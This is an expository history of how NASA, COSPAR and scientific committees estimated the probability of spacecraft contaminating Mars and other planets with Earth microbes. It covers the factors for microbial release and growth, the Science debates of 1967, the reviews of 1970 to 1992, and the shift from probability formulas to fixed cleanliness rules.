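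Each way microbes could escape the lander received its own probability of growth. Contact with the ground could push microbes directly into the soil, where they would be safe from ultraviolet light. Vibration or temperature changes could dislodge them from the lander's surface. Dust storms could gradually wear away solid material and free the microbes inside, but those microbes would then have to survive the storm.

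The last column of this table multiplies the two before it.

| How microbes get out | Expected number released | Probability that each grows | Expected number that grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed into the soil | 0.045 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Worn out by dust storms | 14.9 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Shaken off the surface | 0.11 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | about 15 | | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

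Dust storms accounted for about 70 per cent of the risk because they released far more microbes by eroding the lander, even though each of these microbes was 100 times less likely to grow than one pushed into the soil. Most of them came from the roughly 20,000 living microbes assumed in the model to be inside solid materials on the sterilized lander. In this field, "sterilized" meant that engineers had reduced the number of microbes to a required level, so a sterilized lander could still carry thousands of living microbes.

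The total of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per lander was about 16 times below the limit of 10⁻⁴. This slightly overstates the margin, because the limit covered the whole spacecraft and the estimate covered only the lander. The extra detail lowered the estimate only modestly. Multiplying the same 15 released microbes by NASA's single Pg of 10⁻⁶ gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is two and a half times higher.

The model addressed only part of Harrison and North's criticism. It distinguished hard landings from soft ones but ignored the landing site, and it still used the expected number of growing microbes as the probability of contamination. That shortcut can only overstate the risk, so ignoring the landing site is the more serious problem.

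North and colleagues then asked which inputs most affected the result. It was especially sensitive to whether Mars had usable water and whether microbes would die before reaching it. It also depended heavily on how many microbes could tolerate cold and a lack of oxygen, and whether they would find nutrients. Laboratories could have tested whether the microbes that survived heat sterilization would grow under Martian conditions, given water and shelter from ultraviolet light. Sagan and colleagues had raised that question years earlier, but North and colleagues found that it had received little attention until recently.

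They also treated 16 inputs as uncertain and calculated how better information might change the estimate. The revised figure had a 50 per cent chance of falling below 10⁻⁶ and a few per cent chance of exceeding the limit of 10⁻⁴. Further research would therefore most likely lower the estimate, but the small chance of a high figure strongly affects the average. A 3 per cent chance that the true figure is 10⁻⁴ contributes 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the average, which is half of the published estimate.

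### Counting the cost of caution

The Stanford model estimated how likely contamination was, but it could not show whether a limit of 10⁻⁴ was sensible. Steg and Cornell had earlier addressed that question by comparing contamination with lost data.

Steg and Cornell's model gives each mission four possible outcomes, depending on whether it contaminates Mars and whether it returns good data. They assumed a 0.9 chance of a soft landing and a 0.9 chance of collecting good data after one, so even a mission carrying no microbes had a 19 per cent chance of failing to return good data. A mission carrying a living organism had a 1 per cent chance of contaminating Mars. They also assumed that contamination would spread before the next mission and spoil all later data.

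This is why ordinary failures dominated their results. If every mission's data were equally valuable, delaying the programme by one mission to cut the chance of a living organism aboard from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ would have been worthwhile only if contamination were nearly ten times as bad as losing the data from all 30 missions.

Steg and Cornell also tried a version in which early missions were worth much more than later ones, with the first providing a quarter of the programme's total value. In this version, a delay that eliminated one mission but cut the chance of a living organism from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² raised the expected loss from 22.6 to 39.6. This result depends on which mission the delay eliminates. They wrote that a delay would cut off the last missions, but their figures subtract the value of the first. If the programme loses its last and least valuable mission instead, the expected loss after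 the delay is only about 20, so the delay is worthwhile.

In the equal-value version of North and colleagues' model, contaminating Mars loses at most 200 points: 100 for the contamination itself and up to 100 for spoiled data. Removing the Stanford estimate's risk of 6 × 10⁻⁶ is therefore worth at most 0.0012 points, while one mission's data are worth 3.3. On those values, eliminating the remaining risk would be a mistake if it added more than about 1 in 2,800 to the chance of losing a mission's data. If the contamination itself is ten times as bad, the figure is about 1 in 500. People can disagree about the values, but the model makes the disagreement explicit. North and colleagues wanted future quarantine decisions to include this kind of comparison.

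### What the calculation was good for

The procedure gave engineers a target and considerable freedom in how to meet it. Wolfson describes years of studies in which the Viking project compared ways of staying within its allocation. With repeated microbe counts during assembly, engineers could correct a problem before the final heating.

Listing the possible sources of contamination also helped NASA decide what to test. Planners of an earlier Mars mission did not know whether they would have to sterilize a five-ton engine that would fire near the planet. General Electric put measured numbers of microbes into three types of engine, fired them 22 times and counted the survivors. Few microbes survived in the solid-fuel engines, and some liquid propellants were themselves lethal to microbes. Without the list, planners could easily have overlooked the engine or sterilized it unnecessarily at great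 expense.

Breaking the problem into parts also made expert judgement easier to examine. Harrison and North doubted that even scientists could sensibly judge probabilities much below 1 in 100 directly. They suggested asking whether an expert would rather bet on the event or on being dealt a royal flush in poker, which has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Better still, the expert could judge a series of more familiar probabilities, such as the chance of a hard landing and then the chance of a release given a hard landing. Experts who still disagreed could find the step where their estimates diverged.

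None of this could prove that a mission had met its limit. Chamberlain conceded that testing such small probabilities would be hopelessly slow and expensive, and that the chance of having missed an important route to contamination might exceed the small allowance for unforeseen routes. Chamberlain still thought the model worth using, and wanted engineers to treat the allocations as guidelines wherever they could not calculate a probability. Harrison and North argued that if NASA kept the simple formula, its Pc was just one possible index of the threat, with no special significance except that an international agreement had adopted it.

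## Attempts to estimate microbial release and growth on other planets

Most of the argument over the contamination formula was about two factors, the chance that a microbe gets out of the spacecraft and the chance that it then grows. Sagan and Coleman had assumed that every living microbe on a lander gets out and that each one then has a 1 in 100 chance of contaminating Mars. In March 1967 *Science* published two articles calling for looser rules, and the argument continued into 1968.

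### The dispute in *Science*

Horowitz, Sharp and Davies (1967), in *Planetary Contamination I*, argued that Mars was more hostile to life than people had supposed and that COSPAR should therefore ease its requirements. They thought that microbes sealed inside a lander would almost never get out, and that any that did would almost never reproduce. If so, engineers could sterilize only the outer surfaces. Davies seems to be the same R. W. Davies who in 1960 had proposed a limit of one in a million per mission.

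Microbes inside solid parts can escape from an intact lander only if something wears the parts away. Acrylic plastic left in deserts on Earth loses just under a millimetre every few decades, and Horowitz and colleagues doubted that Martian winds could move sand at all. They calculated that this would take winds of 145 to 250 km/h, while a recent estimate put the maximum at 80 to 160 km/h. They also doubted that microbes could grow there. They believed that Mars was geologically inactive, so no underground heat would bring water to the surface. Salt-loving microbes might live in brine, but they maintained that all of these need oxygen. Horowitz (1967), in *Microorganisms on Mars*, told critics that much of the evidence, including Mariner 4 data, had not existed when COSPAR adopted its limits in 1964.

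The argument is good because the probabilities of the two steps multiply. If one buried microbe in 10,000 gets out and one in 10,000 of those grows, a lander carrying 1,000 buried microbes would lead to an expected 10⁻⁵ microbes growing on Mars, even without heating. Neither step has to be impossible for the argument to work. Skipping the heating would also avoid heat damage to the equipment. Steg and Cornell used Sagan and Coleman's values for both steps but remarked that release and growth were probably much less likely than those values implied.

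Sagan and colleagues answered that the probabilities behind these objections were uncertain by factors of 100 or more. They considered the two wind calculations so rough that the results were effectively identical, and noted that astronomers had often seen yellow clouds on Mars that looked like blowing dust. Mariner 9 confirmed that dust blows on Mars when it arrived during a planet-wide dust storm in 1971. Over a few decades on Mars, a lander would go through some 14,000 temperature swings of about 100 °C, and nobody had tested what that would do to a spacecraft. They were more worried about a crash. Missile tests had shown that even at impact speeds of 0.6 km/s or less, a significant part of the missile ends up outside the crater, and it was known from germ-warfare shells that microbes can survive such an impact.

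Sagan and colleagues also declined to rule out growth. Salt lowers the freezing point of water, and a pool might last under a layer of its own ice. Experiments in Sagan's laboratory suggested that thin films of liquid water form on Mars on most tropical mornings, and other experiments suggested that many microbes can grow with only 15 minutes of liquid water a day. Sagan and colleagues thought the 1 in 100 figure might even be too low, because mission planners would aim for the warmest and wettest places they could find. Microbes from Earth would do best in those places, and contamination there would do the most harm to later experiments.

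The underlying disagreement was about how to treat a small product of probabilities. Sagan and colleagues refused to count a small compound risk as zero when the stakes were so high, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to relax the standards. That rule is reasonable because a delayed mission can fly later, but nobody can clean up a contaminated planet. However, it doesn't establish how much proof is enough or account for the data that might be lost because of sterilization. Sagan and colleagues partly met the first objection by naming experiments that would change the estimates. For example, researchers could mix bacteria with powdered iron oxide, shine ultraviolet light on the mixture and count the survivors.

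The same three scientists, now with Levinthal as first author, soon proposed a way to proceed without settling the matter. They wanted missions to rely only on probabilities that people could estimate within a narrow range, such as the chance that an orbiter hits Mars or that a heated lander still carries a living microbe. Orbiters would go first and gather the information needed to better estimate the other probabilities. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the uncertain factor, because the Florence group had used an estimate of growth to arrive at the 10⁻⁴ limit that heated landers were supposed to meet.

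In the companion article, *Planetary Contamination II* (1967), Murray, Davies and Eckman argued instead that the Soviet Union's Zond 2 might have hit Mars, and that future Soviet landers would carry microbes there whatever the Americans did. Unless the Soviet Union provided more information, they wanted NASA to accept gas and other sterilization methods that need no heat, and only keep the American contribution well below the Soviet one.

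Sagan and colleagues compared this to throwing matches into a dry forest because the person in front has thrown one, even though that match might not have started a fire. They also pointed out that the two articles conflict, because if Earth microbes have almost no chance of growing on Mars, Zond 2 did no harm. But the articles can also be read together as a dilemma. If Earth microbes can't grow on Mars, heating is pointless, and if they can, the Soviets may have ruined the planet already. The second possibility is a weak reason to stop heating, because a 10 per cent chance that Mars is already contaminated would make protecting it worth only about 10 per cent less. Sagan and colleagues accepted a proportionate reduction like this, and suggested sending the Soviet Union batteries that could survive sterilization.

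### How errors grow in a product

Sagan and colleagues grouped the evidence under release, survival, spread and growth. The number of microbes aboard is a fifth factor. Estimates for a Viking-type capsule ranged from 100,000 to one billion microbes, making this number about as uncertain as the other four factors.

Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five factors, each of which could be up to 100 times too high or too low. If all five are 100 times too low, the estimate is too low by a factor of 100⁵, or 10¹⁰. If the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the true risk could therefore be anywhere from 10⁻²⁰ to 1.

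That is the worst case, because all the errors have to point the same way. If they are independent, some will cancel. Errors in a product add as exponents, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = √20 ≈ 4.5

The product is then uncertain by a factor of about 30,000 either way. Sagan and colleagues had suggested that if people's commitment to protecting Mars was uncertain by a factor of 100, each parameter needed roughly similar precision. That is too lenient with five parameters, because knowing the product to within a factor of 100 requires knowing each parameter to within a factor of about 8 if the errors are independent, and 2.5 in the worst case.

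The factors are unlikely to be completely independent, since several depend on the same facts about Mars. If the atmosphere is thicker than expected, the wind can wear down a lander faster and liquid water can last longer, so someone who underestimated release probably underestimated growth too. Deliberate caution also compounds. If five specialists each raise their estimate tenfold to be safe, the product is 100,000 times too high, possibly without any of them knowing.

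Horowitz and colleagues could still be right despite wide uncertainty. If the best estimate is a million times below the limit, the true value could be 30,000 times higher than estimated and still be under the limit, but not 10¹⁰ times higher. Their case therefore depended on how much errors in the same direction could compound, as well as on how hostile Mars was.

### Breaking things to measure release

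Experiments on Earth could at least narrow the estimates of release. Schalkowsky, Hall and Kline, in *Potential Effects of Recent Findings on Spacecraft Sterilization Requirements* (1969), divided a lander's microbes into those on open surfaces, those trapped between parts and those buried inside solid material. They assumed that a soft landing frees only microbes on the outside of the lander. In a crash, microbes trapped between parts also escape if the impact is fast enough, and some buried microbes escape if the material breaks.

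For the buried microbes they used a fracture ratio, the newly exposed area divided by the original volume. A microbe counts as free if it lies within about a micrometre of a broken surface, so the fraction released is

fraction released = fracture ratio × 10⁻⁶ metres

They gave the example of a solid cube, a foot on each side, that breaks into about 260,000 pieces, each about 5 millimetres across. The fracture ratio is then about 1,200 per metre, and only 0.12 per cent of the buried microbes get out. To release all of them, the crash would have to grind the material into micrometre-sized dust. With Sagan and Coleman's 1 in 10 chance of a crash, a buried microbe's overall chance of release would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, whereas Sagan and Coleman had assumed 1.

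One input, the exposure depth, came from laboratory experiments with fractured materials. These had put it at 3 micrometres, partly because the nutrient medium soaked in a little. Schalkowsky and colleagues thought the choice between 1 and 3 micrometres hardly mattered compared with the other uncertainties.

However, their model left out slow erosion, which accounted for most of the release in the later estimate by North and colleagues. They estimated that dust storms would free roughly 7 in 10,000 of the microbes buried in a Viking lander. Both results supported Horowitz and colleagues' view that few buried microbes would get out, though neither was zero.

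### From one in a hundred to one in a million

Nobody could test growth in the same way without a sample of Mars. *Contamination of Planets*, a 1967 letter to *Science*, was mainly concerned with the growth probability (Pg) in the Sagan–Coleman model. The accepted value of Pg changed enormously over the next decade.

In the mid-1960s, Sagan and Coleman put the probability that a microbe released on Mars would grow at 10⁻². In 1969 Schalkowsky and colleagues used 10⁻³, which they said was considered conservative at the time. With a permitted risk of 10⁻⁵ per mission, that allowed a lander to release an average of 0.01 living microbes. In December 1970 a Space Science Board review gave a best estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁹, more than 300,000 times lower than the 1969 figure, although nobody had yet examined Martian soil.

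The review began by listing the conditions that the hardiest Earth organisms would need for growth. The temperature had to reach 0 °C for at least half an hour a day. Water activity, a measure of how available water is, had to be at least 0.95, where pure water is 1. The site also needed nutrients, moderate acidity, shelter that cut ultraviolet light more than a thousandfold, and no chemicals that block growth. All these conditions had to occur at nearly the same time. Writing out the list probably lowered the estimate, because a damp patch on Mars is easier to imagine than one that meets every requirement.

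The Board also put the chance that Pg exceeded 10⁻⁴ at less than one in a thousand. If the uncertainty in the exponent follows a bell curve centred on the best estimate, with exactly one chance in a thousand of exceeding 10⁻⁴, the average value of Pg is about 9 × 10⁻⁷. This is some 300 times the best estimate, because rare high values dominate the average. A formula for the expected number of microbes that grow should use the average.

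NASA's choice of 10⁻⁶ for Viking looks like a compromise between the best estimate and the upper figure, and there is no sign that NASA calculated an average. But under that assumption about the curve, 10⁻⁶ was close to the right number to use in the formula, and most of the apparent safety margin of 300 was not real.

### Six factors for the surface of Mars

The two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976. A committee of the Space Science Board then revised Pg in the National Research Council's *Recommendations on Quarantine Policy for Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, and Titan* (1978). (The Research Council is the arm of the National Academies that runs its studies.)

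Viking's findings had made Mars look less hospitable to Earth life. Its instruments detected no organic compounds in the soil, down to parts per billion, apart from traces of contamination from Earth. Moistened soil, even from under a rock, gave off oxygen, which suggested that it contained strong oxidants, chemicals that would attack both microbes and their food. The committee expected these oxidants nearly everywhere on the surface because they almost certainly came from reactions involving the atmosphere, although the landers had sampled only a few square metres at two sites.

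The committee lowered the 1970 review's minimum temperature for the growth of Earth organisms from 0 °C to −15 °C, and its minimum water activity from 0.95 to about 0.9. It argued against a lower temperature limit partly because shops and warehouses had stored billions of cartons of frozen food near −18 °C with no reports of microbial spoilage. Mars still did not meet the conditions for growth. The committee estimated that the ground at a depth of 24 centimetres never gets warmer than about −50 °C at the landing sites, or −35 °C in the southern hemisphere.

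It recommended three values, each an upper limit:

- below 10⁻¹⁰ within 6 centimetres of the surface, everywhere between the polar caps
- below 10⁻⁸ for deeper ground in the same regions
- below 10⁻⁷ for the permanent polar caps

The committee considered growth extremely unlikely both in deeper ground and in the polar caps. It estimated 10⁻⁸ for deeper ground and 10⁻⁷ for the caps, more because it knew less about the caps than because they seemed more hospitable. The value for the caps applied only to microbes released there directly. If microbes blew in from elsewhere, ultraviolet light would probably kill unshielded ones within minutes, and dust that shielded them would also expose them to oxidants.

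A footnote explains how the committee reached 10⁻¹⁰.

| Condition for growth near the surface | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Liquid water with a high enough activity | < 10⁻² |
| The microbe survives repeated freezing and thawing | < 10⁻¹ |
| The microbe avoids lethal ultraviolet light | < 10⁻¹ |
| Suitable organic compounds in suitable concentrations | ≪ 10⁻² |
| No powerful oxidants | ≪ 10⁻³ |
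| The microbe can live without oxygen | 10⁻¹ |
| Product | < 10⁻¹⁰ |

Multiplying these numbers requires each one to be conditional on those before it, and at least two don't seem to be. The committee believed that oxidants had destroyed the organic compounds, so a place without oxidants would be much more likely to have organic compounds than a typical place on Mars. If the chance of suitable compounds there is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100, the product rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

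Water may belong to the same group. In two of Viking's experiments, the first dose of water used up whatever in the soil was reacting, and later doses did nothing. The committee took this as evidence that the soil had not been wet recently. It also suggests that any wet patch might have fewer oxidants. If one wet patch in ten had no oxidants, and half of those had suitable organic compounds, the product would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the value NASA had used for Viking before the landings.

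These are illustrations, and the committee had reasons to resist them. It found it hard to imagine a place that microbes could reach but the atmosphere could not, so fresh oxidants might soon replace any that water removed. It also used the symbol ≪ to show that it considered two of the probabilities to be well below the numbers it multiplied. Still, the chance of liquid water was partly a guess, since Viking carried no instrument designed to detect it, and given the committee's own evidence, the final figure could easily change by a factor of 50 or more.

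A change that size could affect how a spacecraft had to be treated. Barengoltz and colleagues estimated that, with typical microbe counts and allocations, a Pg of 10⁻⁹ or more required active measures such as heating, while lower values generally required only assembly in a clean room. A lander on the Martian surface could therefore go without heating at a Pg of 10⁻¹⁰ but not at 5 × 10⁻⁹.

### How Jupiter lost seven orders of magnitude

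The committee's report also compares two sets of estimates for the giant planets to show how the estimates for Jupiter and Saturn changed. The first set comes from a 1974 report on Jupiter and the second from a 1976 report on Uranus.

| Factor | 1974 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Radiation | 1 | Below 1, no value given |
| Liquid water | 1 | 1 |
| Nutrients | 10⁻¹ | < 10⁻³ |
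| Ability to live without oxygen | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻¹ |
| Tolerance of ammonia | 10⁻² | < 10⁻⁴ |
| Growth in airborne droplets | No value given | < 10⁻³ |
| Avoiding air currents that lead to lethal heat | 10⁻³ | < 10⁻³ |
| Product | 10⁻⁷ | < 10⁻¹⁴ |

Nutrients and ammonia each account for two orders of magnitude of the fall. The other three, almost half of the total, come from adding a factor for growth in droplets, which had no value in the earlier list. The committee had a good reason to include it, since nobody had ever reported an Earth organism completing its life cycle in the air.

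Multiplying by another probability can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. An analyst who keeps adding obstacles will therefore keep getting smaller estimates, unless they adjust the earlier factors for obstacles those factors already include. For instance, a microbe that can live on the nutrients in a Jovian cloud may already be the kind that can grow in droplets. For a fair estimate, the analyst also has to look for other routes to growth and add their probabilities. These tables have separate lines for obstacles but none for alternative routes.

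For Jupiter this may not matter much, because a microbe that sinks into lethal heat dies whatever else it can tolerate. Still, estimates made within two years of each other differed by a factor of ten million, 10⁻⁷ versus 10⁻¹⁴, which shows how much the answer could depend on the method. According to Barengoltz and colleagues, the Board proposed the lower value only so that NASA could complete its calculations. With a Pg of 10⁻¹⁴, a spacecraft could carry 100 times the usual number of microbes and still meet its allocation.

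For Mars, Sagan and Coleman's estimate of 10⁻² and the committee's estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ are eight orders of magnitude apart. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) charts estimates that span ten orders of magnitude, so some must be above 10⁻² or below 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why the committee disliked its own numbers

The 1978 committee was confident that Earth organisms could not grow on the Martian surface at the landing sites, and almost as confident about the rest of the surface between the polar caps. It could not completely rule out an oasis where they might grow, but no one had found one. The committee considered the probability of growth "extremely low" but knew of no quantitative basis for assigning it a number. COSPAR's policy required a number, so the committee "reluctantly" supplied one and asked NASA to use it "for these purposes, and these purposes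 alone".

Barengoltz and colleagues quote a blunter statement from the same committee: "The assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate." The committee saw little value in a probability of growth (Pg) when nobody knew which organisms would arrive, in what numbers, with what other microbes, or how the site would change over time. It wanted another approach, preferably based on experiments instead of "generalized guesses". Barengoltz and colleagues add that NASA's scientific advisers had never liked assigning values to Pg and tended to do it as a concession to engineers.

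Harrison and North would have disagreed, because for them a probability expressed what a person believes on the available evidence. Their example was a dropped thumbtack that can land in one of two positions, which they called heads and tails. Someone who has watched it fall for months may know that it behaves like a fair coin. Someone who has only seen a drawing of it may think that any long-run share of heads is equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next drop. But the first person gives ten heads in a row a probability of about 1 in 1,000, while the second gives it 1 in 11.

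A single probability may not show whether the person giving it knows a great deal or nothing, but their answers to other questions will reveal ignorance. The 1970 review conveyed uncertainty better than the 1978 report because it gave both a best estimate and an upper figure, which showed readers how unsure the Board was. The 1978 committee had more doubts about the whole exercise, but it gave only one limit for each region, so NASA's calculations did not reflect those doubts.

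The committee, too, had to judge the risk. It concluded that an ordinary soft landing between the polar caps no longer required heating the whole lander, and that NASA could lower the unsterilized Viking orbiters to 300 kilometres. It also said it would object if unnecessary sterilization forced a mission to give up an experiment. This advice assumes that microbial growth is unlikely enough to accept, whether or not anyone states a probability.

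But the thumbtack example doesn't fully answer the committee, because a person who has never seen the tack fall still knows the two ways it can land. Harrison and North's advice to judge an unlikely event step by step also requires knowing the steps. No one could list the kinds of oasis that Mars might have, or all the microbes on a spacecraft that might survive in one. An expert can always give a number anyway, but other experts have little to check it against.

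### A limit of a hundred billion microbes

COSPAR dropped its overall ceiling in 1984, but Pg came up again when NASA began planning MESUR, a network of small Mars landers. In 1991 a panel of microbiologists and other specialists reviewed the 1978 values. Klein (1993), in *Planetary protection issues for the MESUR mission*, reports that the panel agreed almost unanimously that the values were either appropriate or too high.

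By then estimates of Pg had been falling steadily for more than twenty years. This doesn't prove that the early estimates were biased. When a small average depends on a few unlikely possibilities, most new evidence will lower it. The rare discovery of an oasis would raise the estimate of Pg a lot, but each year without one should lower it, even if every estimate was reasonable at the time.

In 1992, a task group considered the panel's findings in the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*. It agreed that Pg was too small to matter and recommended no longer trying to calculate Pc. It showed why with a worked example for one microbe on a lander.

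| Step | Value used |
|---|---|
| Survives vacuum, temperature and ultraviolet light in space | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² or less |
| Arrives at Mars | 1 |
| Survives entry into the atmosphere | about 1 |
| Gets from the lander into the soil | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ |
| Grows | < 10⁻¹⁰ |

These ranges give a product between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁵, and the task group took 10⁻¹⁴. The permitted number of microbes is then

10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁴ = 10¹¹

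Under the formula, a lander with a surface area of 100 square metres could have carried 100,000 microbes on every square centimetre, or 10¹¹ in total. That is about ten times as many as Sagan and Coleman had estimated for a completely unsterilized spacecraft.

The calculated limit is lenient for two reasons. The calculation applies the whole ceiling of 10⁻³ to a single lander, and using Viking's allocation of 10⁻⁴ per spacecraft would lower the limit to 10¹⁰. It also counts only microbes on surfaces that touch the soil and assumes a successful landing, so it omits the crashes that worried Sagan and colleagues and the dust storms in the Stanford model.

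The task group offered the result to illustrate how uncertain the method was, but a single answer of 10¹¹ doesn't show the uncertainty. Changing Pg shows it better, since the limit falls to 10⁸ with the 1978 value for the polar caps and to 10⁷ with NASA's value for Viking. A huge limit also isn't absurd in itself. If Earth microbes have almost no chance of growing on Mars, a formula for the risk of growth should allow a great many of them, and the task group concluded unanimously that growth was not a significant hazard.

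Harrison and North's objection that the microbes' fates are linked also matters more at such high numbers. Suppose there is a 10⁻⁵ chance that Mars has oases within reach and that, if it does, each microbe entering the soil alive has a 10⁻⁵ chance of growing. Pg is then 10⁻¹⁰, as in the task group's example. Of the 10¹¹ microbes, 10⁷ enter the soil alive, so about 100 would grow if the oases exist, and none would if they don't. On these assumptions, the formula gives a risk of 10⁻³, a hundred times the real risk of about 10⁻⁵. Adding more microbes would barely change the real risk, so a 10⁻³ ceiling on risk would not limit their number. The task group made a related observation, that widely scattered microbes would be more likely to find a suitable niche.

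A better objection to the formula is that it measured only one kind of harm. It gave dead microbes zero weight because they can't grow. But by 1992 laboratory methods could detect single cells, and dead cells or their fragments could spoil a search for Martian life. The task group considered this a significant threat, so it recommended sterilizing landers with life-detection experiments at least as thoroughly as Viking, and cleaning other landers without sterilizing them. It also warned against looking for life where an unsterilized spacecraft had already landed. More accurate estimates of Pg would not have changed any of this advice.

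The task group saw no use in further attempts to estimate Pg. It thought laboratory simulations could help a little, but learning how long any liquid water lasts near the Martian surface would probably require instruments on Mars or returned samples. It conceded that even those might not provide the answer. In 2012 another National Academies committee called Pg impossible to estimate.

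## Why NASA and COSPAR dropped the calculation, 1978 to 1984

The 1978 committee asked for another approach, but COSPAR's ceiling of one in a thousand still applied, so NASA had to keep using the committee's growth estimates. Over the next three years NASA looked for simpler procedures. The best evidence of its reasons is the proposal that Barengoltz and three colleagues completed in September 1981. Three of the four worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the Voyager and Galileo missions, and the fourth was Perry Stabekis of Exotech. G. L. Hobby, one of the three at JPL, had worked with Horowitz on a Viking experiment to look for life.

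They thought the old policy had worked well for years. But estimates of the probability of growth (Pg) had become so small and uncertain that they severely strained a system based on probabilities.

### Four reasons for a new policy

Their first reason was that scientists now thought contamination was less dangerous. In the 1960s, biologists had used strict rules to make up for their ignorance, because the research needed to learn more would have delayed exploration for years. By 1981 the Space Science Board's committee had reassessed the danger, and Barengoltz and colleagues also saw an "obvious need" to relieve projects of unnecessary burdens.

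Spacecraft had also found harsh conditions almost everywhere. Temperatures in the clouds of Venus are mild between about 48 and 60 kilometres up, but the clouds seemed to consist mostly of sulfuric acid droplets. A microbe there would have to grow in mid-air, in strong acid, with very little water. Voyager 1 had found that Saturn's moon Titan was about −180 °C. The Viking results from Mars were also discouraging.

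The third reason was that the mathematical model was unreliable. Pg, the least certain factor, had the most influence on the result, and some of the other factors had little experimental support.

Finally, NASA planned fewer missions, mostly to places that needed little protection, and had put off further exploration of Mars until the 1990s. Barengoltz and colleagues conceded that in principle a policy should not depend on the launch schedule, but thought it should at least fit the missions NASA expected to fly.

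Smaller hazards, harsher planets and fewer missions are all reasons for relaxing the requirements on spacecraft, but NASA could have done that within the formula by entering a lower Pg or dividing the ceiling among fewer missions. Only the model's unreliability is a reason to stop using the formula.

### What the formula required of planned missions

Barengoltz and colleagues also had practical complaints. A mission's allocation still depended on how many later missions NASA expected to send to the same planet, and that forecast had caused trouble since 1965. Each new project had to negotiate its own requirements and parameter values, and Barengoltz and colleagues expected projects to seek waivers frequently.

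Galileo, an orbiter and probe bound for Jupiter, shows how little the calculation could settle. Its allocation was 10⁻⁴ for Jupiter and 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ for each of Jupiter's moons. With a Pg of 10⁻¹⁴, Galileo would meet these limits even if it carried 50 times as many microbes as Voyager, so no one would need to count them.

The project and NASA's planetary protection office had still not agreed on how to control contamination. In 1976 COSPAR had recommended clean rooms comparable to Viking's for all missions to the outer planets, though it described the probability of microbial growth there as extremely low. The formula could not settle the disagreement because the recommendation did not depend on it. Another team, whose spacecraft would fly past Jupiter on its way to the Sun's poles, planned to argue that its mission was exempt because it was not exploring the outer planets.

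For some missions the formula did matter. NASA was considering a radar orbiter for Venus, which would eventually fall into the atmosphere. Barengoltz and colleagues assumed that it would carry 2 × 10⁷ microbes, and the official Pg for the atmosphere was 10⁻⁹. If the orbiter was certain to fall in, the calculation gave

2 × 10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.02

A typical allocation was 6 × 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times lower. The project would have had to count microbes and perhaps reduce their number, or choose an orbit that would last longer. A probe to Titan had a similar problem, with an estimated 10⁸ microbes and a Pg of 10⁻¹⁰.

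The Pg value for Venus dated from 1973, before the Pioneer Venus mission, and the value for Titan predated Voyager's temperature measurements. Lowering them to about 3 × 10⁻¹² and 6 × 10⁻¹³ would have brought both missions within a typical allocation. Barengoltz and colleagues would probably have accepted such values, since they called growth on Titan impossible and growth on Venus extremely remote.

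No experiment could have distinguished 10⁻¹⁰ from 6 × 10⁻¹³, so a project that needed the lower figure could argue for it, and few people could have proved it wrong. Barengoltz and colleagues complained that the ceiling encouraged projects to show compliance through what people called the "numbers game". They didn't explain the phrase, but these two missions show how a project could meet the ceiling by arguing for a lower estimate.

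| Planned mission | Under the formula | Under the 1981 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo | Within its limits, but contamination control still in dispute | Documents only |
| Solar polar mission, passing Jupiter | Expected to be within its limits | Documents only |
| Comet flyby or probe | No official Pg for comets | Documents only |
| Venus radar orbiter | Likely to exceed its limit | Documents only |
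| Saturn orbiter with a Titan probe | Likely to exceed its limit | Documents only |
| Mars sample return | Outbound rules for landers, but no detailed rules for the return | Outbound rules somewhat looser than Viking's, with strict containment on return |

The Space Shuttle added to the pressure because NASA then planned to launch all its planetary spacecraft on it, which would expose them to more microbes. Older rockets carried a spacecraft inside a protective shroud, which technicians closed before it reached the launch pad. A spacecraft launched on the Shuttle would pass through buildings not designed as clean rooms and might share the cargo bay with an uncleaned payload.

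Barengoltz and colleagues called a separate contamination shroud a "severe and costly requirement", and their proposal would have reserved it mainly for Mars landers and sample-return missions. They admitted that the Shuttle's unknown but probably high contamination was an obstacle to acceptance of the new policy. NASA had begun to measure microbes in the launch buildings but stopped before finishing. The number of microbes was one of the few factors in the formula that NASA could measure, so this gap did not result from uncertainty about other planets.

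### Rules in place of estimates

Barengoltz and colleagues proposed that NASA ask its scientific advisers what requirements a spacecraft should meet, instead of asking them for a Pg and calculating the requirements from it. NASA would set the requirements according to the target and the type of mission. An adviser worried about Mars could recommend cleaning a lander without first deciding whether a microbe's chance of growing there was 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹⁰.

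Their example was COSPAR's clean-room recommendation, which they said turned scientific judgement into a procedure without "cloaking" it in "semi-quantitative form". Yet they wanted to drop that requirement for the outer planets. They doubted that it was reasonable, and thought that any benefit to a spacecraft's reliability was not the concern of planetary protection. These positions are consistent, because a judgement can be in a useful form and still be wrong. A plain rule can also make a disagreement easier to see, since engineers know what a clean room costs but few of them could argue with a biologist about Pg.

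As long as a limit on Pc still applies, choosing a level of cleanliness assumes a value of Pg, even if nobody calculates one. If NASA allowed a Titan probe to carry 10⁸ microbes, for example, it was either assuming that Pg was below about 6 × 10⁻¹³ or accepting a greater risk than its old allocation allowed. The National Academies made the same point in 2006 about later rules for Mars, which fixed the level of cleanliness without mentioning Pg. Leaving Pg out of the paperwork can avoid a pointless argument, but it can also make the assumption harder to find.

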